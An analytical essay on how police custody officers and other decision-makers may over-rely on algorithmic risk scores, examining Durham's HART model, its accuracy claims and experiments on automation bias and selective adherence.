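# Over-reliance on risk scores in custody decisions and the case for adding written rules

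## Custody decisions, risk scores and what counts as over-reliance

Police, prison and court staff in many countries use risk scores to help decide whom to hold, release or supervise. A risk score is a number or level, computed from data about a person, that estimates the chance of a defined future event such as rearrest. Some are short points tables that can be added up by hand. Others are learned scores, whose weights or branches a statistical or machine-learning method has fitted to past cases. A person usually makes the final decision, on the theory that someone looking at the case will notice when the score is wrong. People disagree about whether this happens, and about what counts as a failure to notice.

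Geoffrey Barnes, a criminologist who helped build a risk score for the police in Durham, England, describes a typical case in an article from the University of Cambridge. At three o'clock on a Saturday morning, an officer must decide what to do with a man who had drugs on him but no weapons, and who has no record of violent or serious crime. The officer can bail him in the morning or keep him locked up for two days so that he comes to court on Monday. In England and Wales, this decision falls to the custody officer, the police officer responsible for a detained person and for decisions about their detention. The code of practice on detention, *PACE Code C 2023* (2023), extends the title to any officer doing that job at the time.

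The officer knows the offence, the man's record, what the search found and how he has behaved since he arrived. Barnes argues that even long experience cannot tell the officer how likely the man is to do serious harm if released. HART, the machine-learned score that Durham police began using in 2016, estimated that likelihood from the histories of people who had been held in the same cells. Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* that a score reflects the average outcome among people who resembled this man in the characteristics the tool records.

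Most of the harm from an officer's mistakes falls on other people. A wrong release harms whoever the man goes on to hurt, while a wrong detention harms the man, his family and his employer, and makes his defence harder to prepare. Kent and colleagues also cite emerging evidence that detention before trial is associated with more convictions and harsher sentences, even after researchers allow for the facts of the case. Lawrence Sherman, who worked with Barnes, estimates that for every suspect who kills while on bail, tens of thousands of non-violent suspects spend longer in a cell than they need to. Wrong detentions are also harder to detect, because nobody learns what a detained man would have done if released, whereas a killing on bail makes the news. An anxious officer therefore has some reason to detain, and a "high" score probably makes that decision easier to defend.

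### Which decision, and which event

The decision to hold or release someone in police custody involves different legal questions before and after charge. Before charge, under section 37 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, *Duties of custody officer before charge* (2022), the officer first decides whether there is enough evidence to charge. If there is not, the officer must release the person, with or without bail, unless there are reasonable grounds for believing that detention is necessary to secure or preserve evidence or to obtain it by questioning. A forecast of reoffending has no direct bearing on that test. After charge, section 38, *Duties of custody officer after charge*, makes release the default for an adult. Exceptions include doubt about the person's name or address, a belief that they will not appear in court, and a belief that detention is necessary to stop them committing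 an offence, interfering with justice or coming to harm. The duty to release also does not apply if the charge is murder. At both stages, an officer who authorises detention must record the grounds in writing.

Barnes's example shows how easily a risk score can measure something other than what the officer needs to predict. The purpose of holding the man until Monday is to get him to court, but HART estimated whether he would commit a new offence in the next two years and how serious it would be. An officer who treats a "high" rating from HART as a reason to expect a missed court date has misread it, however accurate it may be about offending.

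Police also decide whether to deal with a suspect outside the courts, which is known as diversion. Durham's Checkpoint programme was an alternative to prosecution that addressed the causes of offending, and the force wanted to use HART to identify the "moderate" group for it. A mistake here can mean prosecuting someone who could have joined the programme, or admitting someone who should have been prosecuted, but it need not put anyone in a cell. Kent and colleagues argue that the tolerable rate of false alarms depends on the consequences of the decision. Over-predicting risk may be acceptable when it leads to extra protection for a possible victim of domestic abuse, and unacceptable when it leads to detention before trial.

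Once a case reaches court, a judge takes over the decision on release before trial. The two events that matter are failure to appear and rearrest. In *Tools must not conflate multiple distinct predictions*, the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI objects that many American pretrial tools combine both into one number. The two have different causes. A parent without childcare, for example, is more likely to miss a hearing but hardly more likely to commit a crime. They also call for different responses, since a text-message reminder or a lift to court can prevent a missed hearing but not violence. A judge who sees only the combined number cannot tell which response the case calls for.

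Decisions on prison leave and parole concern people already serving a sentence. The authorities want to know whether the prisoner will return from leave or offend once out. Unlike a custody officer, they can draw on months or years of the prisoner's conduct in custody. In immigration detention, the person may face no criminal charge, and the usual concern is that they will disappear before the authorities settle or enforce their case. Authorities reuse scores across these settings more readily than they should. When the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial American risk score, in *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, it required sentencing reports to carry a notice that the tool was developed to inform corrections decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not sentencing.

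In all these uses, a tool that predicts rearrest is predicting a police record. Kent and colleagues note that such records depend on where officers patrol, what victims report and whom prosecutors charge, so a score can predict the record accurately but the underlying conduct less accurately.

### Over-reliance and related terms

Over-reliance, or overtrust, means accepting a tool's output when it is wrong and the available information would have supported a better decision. Under-reliance means rejecting an output that was right. Much of the research drops the condition about available information. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice. The condition matters a lot in custody work. If nothing in the file, in how the person in custody behaved or in what colleagues reported pointed away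 from the score, an officer who followed it into a mistake was unlucky, and no training or redesign of the screen would have helped.

It is also hard to say when a probability is "wrong". Suppose a sound tool gives 100 people a 10% chance of rearrest. About ten of them will be rearrested, and the tool was not mistaken about those ten. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes two ways to judge reliance on advice. Outcome-graded reliance depends on whether the advice proved correct. Strategy-graded reliance depends on whether the person deferred when the tool could be expected to do better than they would, and relied on themselves when it could not. The paper favours the second, because grading by outcome makes the same conduct look good or bad by chance. Custody decisions add a practical reason to agree, because when an officer detains someone on a high score, nobody can find out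 what that person would have done if released. The clearest cases of a wrong score are therefore ones that an officer could recognise at the time, such as a score computed from an out-of-date record, or one that takes no account of a gang that is hunting the suspect.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion and discount information that contradicts it. Over-reliance is one result it can have. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on algorithmic advice in hiring, traces the idea to aviation and healthcare and quotes a formal definition that covers two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, and an error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.

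In an early experiment, reported in *Automation* for NASA, Skitka gave 80 students a simulated flying task. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses, and they knew that the aid could fail while their other instruments were always accurate. When the aid failed to announce six events, the students who had it missed 2.44 of them on average, compared with 0.18 for those without it. On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students followed the recommendation 3.92 times on average. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, because the correct information was on the screen. Over all 100 events, however, the aided group averaged more correct responses than the unaided group, 88.67 compared with 83.68.

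The distinction between errors of commission and omission also applies to custody decisions. Every suspect gets a risk level, but an officer can treat "low" as the absence of a warning. An officer who has read a suspect's threats to a former partner and bails him anyway because the score is low commits an error of commission. If the officer never opened the message log because the low score seemed sufficient, the error is one of omission. A remedy for one error may not prevent the other. For example, a warning to weigh contrary evidence does not help an officer who has not looked for any.

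A third pattern, selective adherence, is following a tool's advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes. An officer who thinks men from a certain estate are dangerous may accept every "high" score for them and dispute every "low", and do the reverse for everyone else. This is harder to spot in totals than the other two patterns, because the officer's overall rate of agreement over a year could match a careful colleague's.

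### Why a high acceptance rate proves little

In public argument, people most often measure over-reliance by the share of cases in which staff keep the tool's output. Critics of VioGén, the Spanish system that scores the risk of repeated violence against women who report a partner or former partner, have relied on such a figure. Some arithmetic shows that it does little to establish whether staff rely on the tool too much.

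If a tool is wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases, by whatever standard, and officers depart from it in 50, they accept its output 95% of the time. If the only possible decisions are hold and release, departing from a wrong output always gives the right decision.

| Where the 50 departures fall | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on wrong outputs | 150 of 200 (75%) | 0 of 800 | 850 |
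| Spread evenly over all cases | 190 of 200 (95%) | 40 of 800 (5%) | 770 |
| All on right outputs | 200 of 200 (100%) | 50 of 800 (6.25%) | 750 |

The acceptance rate is the same in every row. In the top row the officers reject only wrong advice, so they do better than the tool, which gets 800 right by itself. In the bottom row they accept all of its wrong advice and reject 50 correct outputs, so they do worse. Officers who depart from the tool's advice at random also do worse than the tool alone, because it is right more often than not. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, give a more extreme example in which a tool is right two-thirds of the time, people follow it two-thirds of the time, and their final accuracy can be anything from 33.3% to 100%.

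The 95% figure gives some information when combined with the tool's error rate. Because officers departed from the tool only 50 times, they must have followed at least 150 wrong outputs. Calling those cases over-reliance also requires showing that the officers had reason to know the outputs were wrong.

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) collects three tests that researchers use to call an acceptance rate excessive, and they give different results on these numbers. The first is whether the rate exceeds the tool's accuracy. Every row fails this test, including the one in which officers made no needless departure, because 95% is more than 80%. The second is whether people accept wrong advice more often than right advice, and only the bottom row fails it. The third compares how often people accept wrong advice when they would have been right alone with how often they accept right advice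 when they would have been wrong alone. This test cannot be applied here because the table does not record what the officers would have done without the tool.

That missing fact can turn the whole reading around. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance only over cases where the person's own decision and the tool's differ:

reliance = Pr(final decision = tool's output | tool's output ≠ own decision)

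The same 95% acceptance rate can occur with very different levels of reliance. Suppose the officers follow the tool in 950 of the 1,000 cases and never depart from it where they agree. If they would have agreed with it in those 950 cases anyway, they gave way in none of the 50 disagreements, and their reliance is zero. If they would have agreed in only 600 cases, they gave way in 350 of the 400 disagreements, and their reliance is 87.5%.

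Guo and colleagues then compare this figure with that of an ideally rational decision-maker with the same information, and call any excess over-reliance. They separate this from the loss that comes from following the tool about as often as one should, but in the wrong cases. If the number of disagreements is equal, the top and bottom rows of the table show the same reliance and differ only in which cases those disagreements occur. This seems the more useful way to frame the problem for a police force, because telling officers to trust the tool less would make them depart from it more often, which helps only if they do so in the right cases.

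Counting errors without a baseline misleads in the same way. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 medical students prescribe from lists that each contained one dangerous drug. The students missed the danger in 77.8% of scenarios when the alert system was on but failed to warn them, 49.1% when there was no alert system, and 8.3% when the system alerted them correctly. The silent system therefore accounts for about 29 of the 78 percentage points, and the ordinary difficulty of the task accounts for the rest.

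Researchers have two main ways to find out what people would have decided without advice. The first is to record a decision, show the advice and allow a revision, as 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review did. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) cautions that a case in which the first decision already matched the advice cannot show whether the person relied on it. The second, used in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) among other methods, is to give the same cases to a separate group that sees no advice. If 40 of 100 unaided officers would release a man whom the tool marks for detention, and only 10 of 100 do so after seeing its output, the tool has changed 30 of the 40 decisions it could have changed, an acceptance rate of 75%. Neither method can be applied to a custody record that holds only the final decision.

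The decision an officer would make without a score isn't necessarily correct either. Transform Justice (2023), a charity that studies the courts and police custody in England and Wales, found that investigating officers often want suspects held because it helps the investigation, and that they present the decision to the custody officer as nearly settled. Kent and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 31 studies to support their view that risk tools are generally more accurate than unstructured human judgement. They still want officers to be able to depart from a score when the tool doesn't capture the circumstances, and to record their reasons.

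One proposal is to combine a learned risk score with rules written in advance, which can be done in several ways. The rules are explicit if-then statements that people draw from law, policy or expert knowledge, and anyone can read and check them. They would specify the facts that the score leaves out and the cases in which it must not determine the decision.

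## How a learned risk score is built: the Durham police model

Whether written rules can make up for the gaps in a learned score depends on what goes into the score. HART is a useful case because its builders published much more about it than commercial suppliers usually do about their tools. Most of the detail comes from Sheena Urwin's 2016 thesis, *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*. Urwin was head of criminal justice at Durham Constabulary, and Barnes supervised the thesis, so this is largely the builders' own account.

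### From custody records to a forecast

The builders started with about 104,000 custody events that the force recorded from 2008 to 2012. An event is one stay in custody after an arrest, so someone arrested six times appears six times. For each event, the builders computed 34 predictors (the facts the score would use) and checked whether police recorded a new offence over the next two years. A new serious offence, such as murder, wounding, robbery, a sexual offence or a firearms offence, put the event in the "high" group. Any other new offence made it "moderate", and no new offence made it "low".

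The model's 34 predictors include age, gender and two descriptions of where the person lived. Twenty-seven concern the person's history with Durham police, such as how many violent offences they had on record, how old they were at the first one and how long ago the last one was. One of these is the number of intelligence reports about the person, regardless of their content or reliability. The model represents the current arrest only by a count of offences and two yes-or-no entries, one for violence and one for property crime, so an arrest for murder gets the same "yes" for violence as an arrest for a minor assault.

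HART is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. The software builds each tree by repeatedly dividing past cases into groups, each time picking the division that best separates the outcomes. It might first separate people under 25 from everyone else, then divide the younger group by whether they had more than three violent offences, and continue until most cases in each final group have the same outcome. A tree's forecast for a new suspect is the most common outcome in the final group that matches his record.

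A single large tree tends to fit chance patterns in its data that do not recur. A forest reduces this problem by averaging many different trees. HART had 509, each grown from its own random sample of events and a random selection of predictors. Each tree's forecast counted as one vote, and the risk level with the most votes became HART's forecast. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace, Urwin and Barnes, 2018) reports that the trees had more than 4.2 million decision points in total, or roughly 8,000 each. An expert could trace a suspect's path through any one tree, but nobody could give an officer a short and complete reason for the combined result.

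Urwin lists the votes for nine suspects from 2013, before officers had the tool. One man got 414 votes for "high", 87 for "moderate" and 8 for "low", and a court later convicted him of murder. Another got 248 for "high" and 242 for "moderate", and police did not arrest him again in the next two years. Both forecasts were "high", so an officer who saw only the label could not have known that the second man's vote was much closer.

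### Making some errors count more

A forecast can overestimate or underestimate risk, and a police force may consider one error worse than the other. A cost ratio is the number of errors of one kind that the builders will accept to avoid one of the other.

Suppose 100 suspects fall into three groups based on the data. Ten people have a 60% chance of committing a serious offence, 20 have a 30% chance and 70 have a 10% chance. On average, 6, 6 and 7 people in these groups will commit one. If a false alarm and a missed offender count equally, only the first group should be labelled "high", because labelling the second group would add 14 false alarms to catch 6 offenders. If each missed offender counts as three false alarms, the second group should be labelled "high" too, because missing its 6 offenders would count as 18 false alarms, more than the 14 that labelling it would add. The third group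 should still be left out, because missing its 7 offenders would count as 21 false alarms, while labelling it would add 63.

| How errors count | Labelled "high" | Serious offenders among them | False alarms | Serious offenders missed | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 10 | 6 | 4 | 13 | 83 |
| A miss counts three times | 30 | 12 | 18 | 7 | 75 |

In general, if a miss counts *c* times as much as a false alarm, a person should get the label when their chance of a serious offence exceeds 1/(1 + *c*). This threshold is 50% when the errors count equally and 25% when *c* is 3. The label's meaning has changed, although the 20 people in the middle group are no more dangerous than before. An officer who takes "high" to mean "more likely than not" will now be wrong about most of the people with the label.

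A common way to apply a cost ratio in a random forest is to give the rarer, more serious outcome a larger share of the sample used to grow each tree, so that more trees vote for it. Durham's managers chose the ratios for HART. They most wanted to avoid a "low" forecast for someone who then committed a serious offence. Kent and colleagues point out that this builds into the model a value judgement that wrongly restricting a harmless person is less bad than wrongly releasing a dangerous one.

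A "high" forecast made out of caution could also deny a suspect the chance to avoid prosecution through the Checkpoint programme. WIRED UK's *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions* reports that a "high" forecast, like a "low" one, ruled a person out.

### The test on 2013 records

Urwin tested HART on all 14,882 custody events from 2013, none of which the builders had used to train it. This table converts her results to rates per 1,000 events.

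| HART's forecast | Serious offence followed | Only other offences followed | No offence followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 63 | 100 | 22 | 185 |
| Moderate | 49 | 325 | 136 | 510 |
| Low | 7 | 58 | 240 | 305 |
| Total | 119 | 483 | 398 | 1,000 |

The forecast matched the outcome in 62.8% of events, compared with 48% if everyone had been labelled "moderate". Among the people who went on to commit a serious offence, HART had forecast "high" for 52.7%. The builders had earlier estimated 68.5% for overall accuracy and 72.6% for serious offenders, using cases that each tree had left out of its sample. Some loss of accuracy is normal on new data. Urwin also notes that recorded violence and sexual offences rose during the follow-up period, so the trees were applying patterns from 2008 to 2012 to a somewhat different population.

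"Offence" in these results means something close to "arrest by Durham police". Urwin describes six of the people whose outcome counted as serious, and only one, a man convicted of murder, had a conviction for the offence in question. Police took no further action against four of the others, and a court acquitted the fifth. Another man, with a "high" forecast, had accepted a caution for criminal damage but counted as having committed no offence, because he had come to the station voluntarily and the data covered only arrests. Under another definition of offending, some of HART's "errors" might count as successes and some of its "successes" as errors, but six cases, some of them hand-picked, cannot show how often this happens.

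The public heard very different figures. The BBC's *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions* reported in 2017 that "low" forecasts were accurate 98% of the time and "high" forecasts 88% of the time. UKAuthority's *HART system to assess risk of new offending* repeated both numbers. In the thesis, 2.4% of people with a "low" forecast went on to a serious offence, and 12.1% of those with a "high" forecast had no new offence at all. The reported figures match these error rates subtracted from 100% and rounded.

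In each figure, a forecast counts as accurate unless it was wrong by two levels. By HART's own definitions, "low" forecasts were right 78.6% of the time and "high" forecasts 33.8%. More than half of the people in the "high" group reoffended, but not seriously, and the 88% includes all of them as accurate forecasts.

The headline figures are less impressive still when compared with the base rates. In 2013, 88% of all events led to no serious offence, and a "low" forecast raised the probability of that outcome to 98%. Some new offence followed 60% of all events, and a "high" forecast raised that probability to 88%. Both forecasts added real information. But an officer who had read that "high" was 88% accurate, and who knew that it predicted a serious offence, would expect 88 of every 100 such suspects to commit one. The 2013 records suggest that about 34 would. The officer might then dismiss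 good reasons to think that a suspect was one of the other 66.

Urwin's summary, that the force could be "98% sure" of avoiding the worst outcome, is correct only for suspects with a "low" forecast, but it is easy to mistake for a statement about the whole tool. HART's low success rate for "high" forecasts is not unusual. A research summary from Palo Alto University reports that, on average across tools that predict violence, 41% of people classed as high risk went on to commit a violent offence, while 91% of those classed as low risk did not.

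### The trial against officers' own forecasts

From September 2016, custody officers recorded their own forecast for each suspect. They predicted whether Durham police would arrest the person for a new offence within two years, and whether any such offence would be serious. Their answers placed the suspect in one of the same three levels that HART used. Officers could not see HART's forecast, so the comparison measured how well they predicted without help and could not show whether they would defer to the tool.

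Oswald and colleagues report that officers chose the middle category, "moderate", in 61.4% of their forecasts and agreed with HART 55.5% of the time. Urwin gives figures of 63.5% and 56.2% for the first 888 cases. Labels assigned at random in the same proportions would have agreed in about 45% of those cases, so agreement was only modestly better than chance. HART rated 134 of the 888 suspects "high" and officers rated 57 "high", but only 14 suspects were on both lists. Urwin suspects that officers avoided both extremes because mistakes there have the worst consequences.

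Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reported preliminary results for people taken into custody between September 2016 and October 2017. HART was right in 53.8% of cases and officers in 52.2%. Barnes wrote that the algorithm did "noticeably better", which seems too strong for a gap of 1.6 percentage points. Thompson does not give the number of cases, so the gap could be due to chance. HART's accuracy was also nine percentage points lower than on the 2013 records.

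In one of two other comparisons, Thompson writes that HART successfully predicted as high risk 89.8% of the people who returned to custody for a serious offence, against 81.2% for officers. The officers' figure cannot mean what it appears to, because they rated only 6.4% of suspects "high" in the first weeks of the trial, while about 11.9% of events in 2013 led to a serious offence. At those rates, officers could have identified at most 54% of the serious offenders, even if every "high" rating was right.

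The figures would also fit two other readings. They may give the share of people forecast "high" who returned for any offence, which was 88% for HART in 2013, or the share of serious offenders whose forecast was anything other than "low", which was 94%. Neither would measure how well HART or the officers picked out dangerous people.

The last comparison is more informative. Of the people HART rated "low", 78.8% had no new offence, compared with 66.5% of those officers rated "low". HART's figure is almost identical to its 2013 result. In the early cases, HART and the officers used the "low" label about equally often. If that continued, HART was clearly better at identifying people who would not reoffend, which matters in a system that may hold many people needlessly.

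### The dispute over location data, and the end of HART

The two location predictors drew most of the criticism. They were the first part of the suspect's postcode and a Mosaic code, which assigns people to social and demographic types according to where they live. The credit-reference company Experian produces Mosaic, largely for marketing.

Criminologist Andrew Wooff told WIRED UK that he feared a feedback loop: if police respond to "high" forecasts by watching certain areas more closely, they will record more crime there, and the next version of the model will rate residents of those areas as riskier. Privacy International's *Durham Constabulary experiments with predictive policing* adds that a postcode can stand in for a person's social background. The objection applies more directly to Mosaic, because its code explicitly describes social background.

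In evidence to Parliament quoted by the BBC, the developers replied that living in a given postcode "has no direct impact on the result" because the model combines it with all the other predictors. This is true of every predictor in a random forest and does not answer the objection, since two men with identical records could still receive different votes because they live in different places. The force planned to remove one of the two location predictors when it updated the model. WIRED UK identified that predictor as the postcode, which would have left the Mosaic code in place.

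Durham stopped using HART in September 2020, after the research project ended. According to Thompson, it stopped because of the resources needed to keep refining and refreshing the model so that it met ethical and legal standards. Kent and colleagues give the same reason but say the use of HART ended in 2021.

The 2013 test shows why such a model needs regular updates, and Kent and colleagues explain why updating gets harder once police act on the forecasts. If a programme such as Checkpoint stops people with a "moderate" forecast from reoffending, those forecasts will look too pessimistic in the records. A new model trained on the same records would rate similar people as "low", so they would not qualify for the programme that had helped the earlier group.

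### What a score cannot see

HART used only Durham's own records. One of Urwin's cases was a 32-year-old former soldier living outside the force area who was arrested for an assault linked to domestic abuse. Two other forces had made six entries about him in the national intelligence database, about domestic abuse and drugs, and he had a caution and a drink-driving conviction from elsewhere. HART's data contained none of this, and 454 of its 509 trees classed him as low risk. Less than three months later, police arrested him on suspicion of rape but eventually took no further action.

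The vote was that large because the man's file was empty. The model could not distinguish a man with no record anywhere from a man whose only record was outside Durham, and it could forecast "low" for either by a wide margin. A custody officer could have checked the national databases in this case, so accepting the forecast without doing so would have been over-reliance in the strict sense. But Urwin doubts that the missing records would have raised the man's forecast above "moderate", so even a better-informed forecast might not have predicted what followed.

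In five of the nine cases, national records also had warning markers that HART did not use, such as markers for violence or mental illness. Other relevant facts, such as what the suspect said in the van or whether his former partner has moved back in, are not in any database.

Even a very good tool produces mostly false alarms when it predicts very rare harms. Suppose one suspect in 10,000 will kill someone. A tool that would almost certainly flag that person, and would wrongly flag only 5% of the rest, would still flag about 500 people who will not kill anyone for each one who will. HART avoided some of this difficulty by grouping murder with robbery and other serious offences, but officers therefore cannot tell from a "high" forecast which serious offence to expect or what precaution would help.

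A risk score also does not identify causes. In the 2013 data, people with a "moderate" forecast had more drug offences on record than people with a "high" one, 1.2 on average against 0.83. Drug offences do not make people less dangerous. Urwin suggests instead that people with addictions often commit frequent but minor crimes, and the forecast reflects that pattern. An officer therefore cannot use the forecast to work out whether treatment, a bail condition or a night in a cell would change what the person does next. That would require comparing similar people whom the police had treated differently.

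The model leaves out most of the legal grounds for detention. None of its 34 predictors measures the strength of the evidence, doubt about the suspect's name or the chance that he will interfere with a witness. A "high" forecast has some bearing on one ground that applies after charge, the need to prevent a further offence, but HART's two-year horizon is much longer than the days or weeks that bail usually has to cover. Oswald and colleagues, two of whom helped build HART, go further and argue that police should keep algorithms out of some decisions altogether, such as those that affect the right to life or the fundamentals of a fair trial.

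### Equally accurate models can disagree

Even if a score used every relevant fact, its output for a particular person could depend on arbitrary choices made while building it. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, measured this effect with data from RisCanvi, the risk assessment system used in Catalonia's prisons. They used data on more than 10,000 past releases to build 78 simple points-based models that predict whether a person will return to prison for a new crime within five years. All 78 were about equally accurate on the data used to build them and had similar gaps in error rates between groups, so the authorities could have defended adopting any of them. But the points assigned to each factor varied widely between models.

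Singh and Castillo then used all 78 models to predict whether each of the 1,881 people released in 2019 would return to prison. Two models picked at random gave the same person the same prediction 91% of the time. For about 70% of people, all the models made the same prediction. Most of the other 30% were close to the cut-off between the two predictions.

Singh and Castillo call this limited arbitrariness, and it is well below the theoretical worst case. It looks less limited for people in the disputed 30%, because all the disagreement falls on them. Two random models would contradict each other about such a person roughly three times in ten, about as often as if 14 of the 78 models dissented from the rest. Singh and Castillo also required their models to satisfy extra conditions, for instance that progress in rehabilitation must never raise a score. They suggest that this may be one reason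 they found less disagreement than earlier studies of other data.

They propose settling disputed cases in the prisoner's favour by using the lowest score from any of the models. On the 2019 releases, this wrongly flagged 28% of the people who did not return to prison, compared with 43% for their basic scoring method. But it missed 31% of those who did return, up from 17%.

HART probably had the same weakness. In one of Urwin's cases, a man received 198 votes for "low" and 196 for "moderate", and a forest grown from different random samples could easily have reversed that result. An officer needs a much better reason to overrule a forecast of 414 votes to 87 than to overrule one this close.

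### The case for using scores

None of these faults shows that officers would do better without a score. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025), the meta-analysis that Kent and colleagues rely on, pooled studies covering 45,673 judgements of risk. The tools' total scores predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgement did. The advantage remained after the researchers allowed for weaknesses in the studies, and it held across populations, settings and ways of measuring outcomes.

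This is strong evidence that scores add information, but there are two reasons for caution in applying it to a police station. First, Ryland, Burghart and colleagues, in *Risk assessment tools used at the policing stage*, describe the accuracy and reliability of police tools as uncertain, and HART's overall lead over Durham's officers was narrow. Second, Viljoen and colleagues compared tools with people working without them, not with people using a score, who may follow it, ignore it or use it badly.

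Another advantage of scores is consistency, which does not depend on forecasting much better than officers do. Barnes argues that each custody officer develops personal rules for weighing a case, while HART applied the same rules to every suspect. A consistent tool can also repeat the same mistake, as HART would for every arrested person whose record is in another force's files. But it leaves forecasts that researchers can check, which is how they found the weakness of HART's "high" label. Durham had no comparable record of its officers' forecasts until the trial required officers to write them down.

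An older meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues, which Urwin cites, suggests that people are most likely to beat a formula when they have information it lacks. It covered 136 studies from many fields. Human experts clearly outperformed the statistical method in only eight, and in most of those eight they had such extra information.

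## Experiments on whether officers defer to a score

Extra information that lets a person beat a formula helps only if the person still acts on it after seeing the formula's answer. Durham's trial could not test this, because officers made their forecasts without seeing HART's. In other experiments, police officers, civil servants, prison staff or members of the public have decided cases with a machine's advice in front of them. These mostly found less blanket deference than older research on cockpits and hospitals suggested. Some also found that people accept advice more readily when it fits what they already think, though the evidence for this is patchier than the usual summaries imply.

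### Four possible causes of deference

An officer might follow a wrong score for several reasons, and each should leave a different trace.

The simplest explanation for deference is that it saves officers the time needed to read a message log or ring another force. If this is why officers defer, they should do so more on busy shifts and open fewer documents once they have seen a score. Putting contrary evidence on the same screen as the score should then make them defer less. People simplify bail decisions even without a tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), reviewing AI and judicial decisions in *Man and Machine*, describe a 2001 experiment by Dhami and Ayton in which a rule using only two factors best accounted for the decisions of about three-quarters of participants. A score could easily become one of the two factors an officer uses.

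Officers may also defer to a score because they believe a computer has no moods or prejudices, and so give its advice more weight than a colleague's. To test this, researchers can give two groups identical advice and tell one that it came from an algorithm and the other that it came from a human expert. Only extra deference in the first group would point to faith in machines, because people also defer to people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

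Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to stay close to a number seen earlier, even if that number carries little or no information. An officer who sees a score of 70% before reading the file might settle on 60%, but might have settled on 40% if the score had been 30%. If anchoring occurs, people who see the score before the file should end up closer to it than people who see it afterwards. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several experiments that found anchoring among judges and jurors. Anchoring does not depend on trusting the number, so a warning that the tool is unreliable may do little to stop it.

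The last cause is fear of blame. If an officer releases a man with a recorded "high" score and he then hurts someone, the record will count against the officer. To detect this motive, researchers would need to ask officers for a private estimate of the risk as well as a decision. An officer who privately thinks the man is harmless but detains him anyway is following the score to avoid blame, without believing it. Officers with this motive should also depart from "low" scores more freely than from "high" ones.

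### Advice that contradicts an officer's judgement

The best-known police experiment on these questions concerns the pursuit of suspects, not custody. For *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch police officers up to three online cases in the spring of 2021: a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, the officer chose between two places to intercept the fleeing suspects, and a mock AI system recommended one. The researchers had worked out from interviews with officers which place would seem obvious, such as the one near the motorway in the robbery. They randomly varied whether the system recommended the obvious place or the other one, and whether it gave a reason. They had registered their hypotheses in advance, but later changed the wording and the method of analysis.

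Officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7. Across 294 responses, trust averaged about 5.25 when the system recommended the obvious place and 4.87 when it recommended the other one. The difference is statistically significant but modest, about a third of the typical spread in the ratings. Each extra point of trust was associated with roughly 28% higher odds of following the recommendation, though the margin of error puts the increase anywhere from almost zero to about 62%.

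Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are more prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports an existing view, than to automation bias. They also write that officers only trust advice that confirms what they already thought. The ratings do not support so strong a claim, because officers trusted the less obvious recommendations only somewhat less, scoring them well above 4, the midpoint of the scale. The published analysis covers only officers who received a recommendation, so it cannot show how many of them changed their choice because of it.

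The original design included a group without recommendations. *Can explainable ai mitigate decision-making errors induced by algorithms* (Selten, 2021), a master's thesis on the same experiment, reports that group's choices. Across the three cases combined, officers chose the obvious place significantly more often when the system recommended it. A recommendation for the other place had no significant effect overall. These results are the main evidence against general automation bias among these officers.

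In the burglary case, officers without a recommendation split evenly between the two places, so neither recommendation contradicted a shared professional view. Including that case weakens the overall test of what happens when advice goes against an officer's judgement. The stabbing case is a much clearer test, because only 8% of officers without a recommendation chose the less obvious place. Officers who received an unexplained recommendation for that place chose it significantly more often, which looks like automation bias. But the whole experiment had only 67 responses without a recommendation, or about 22 per case, so the 8% probably represents two people, and the size of the effect is very uncertain.

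The overall result is also hard to call confirmation bias. Suppose 70 of 100 officers would choose the motorway without advice, and 85 of 100 choose it when the system recommends it. The extra 15 would otherwise have chosen the other place, so they followed advice that contradicted their own choice, even though it matched what most officers thought. The experiment may therefore show that officers accept advice when it seems plausible, which could be sensible or could be mild deference. It cannot show which, because neither place was the correct answer.

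Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, whose work Selten and colleagues built on, tested trust in machines more directly in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people saw a prediction of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence about them. Some learned that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert. The second experiment, with 904 people, had the same result and also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This pattern, called selective adherence, occurred whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

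The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. It again found no automation bias, but this time it found no selective adherence either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that civil servants had become wary after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities used an algorithm with discriminatory results in handling childcare benefits. That may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result. Civil servants might also be less prone to selective adherence in general, or the earlier finding might be partly due to chance.

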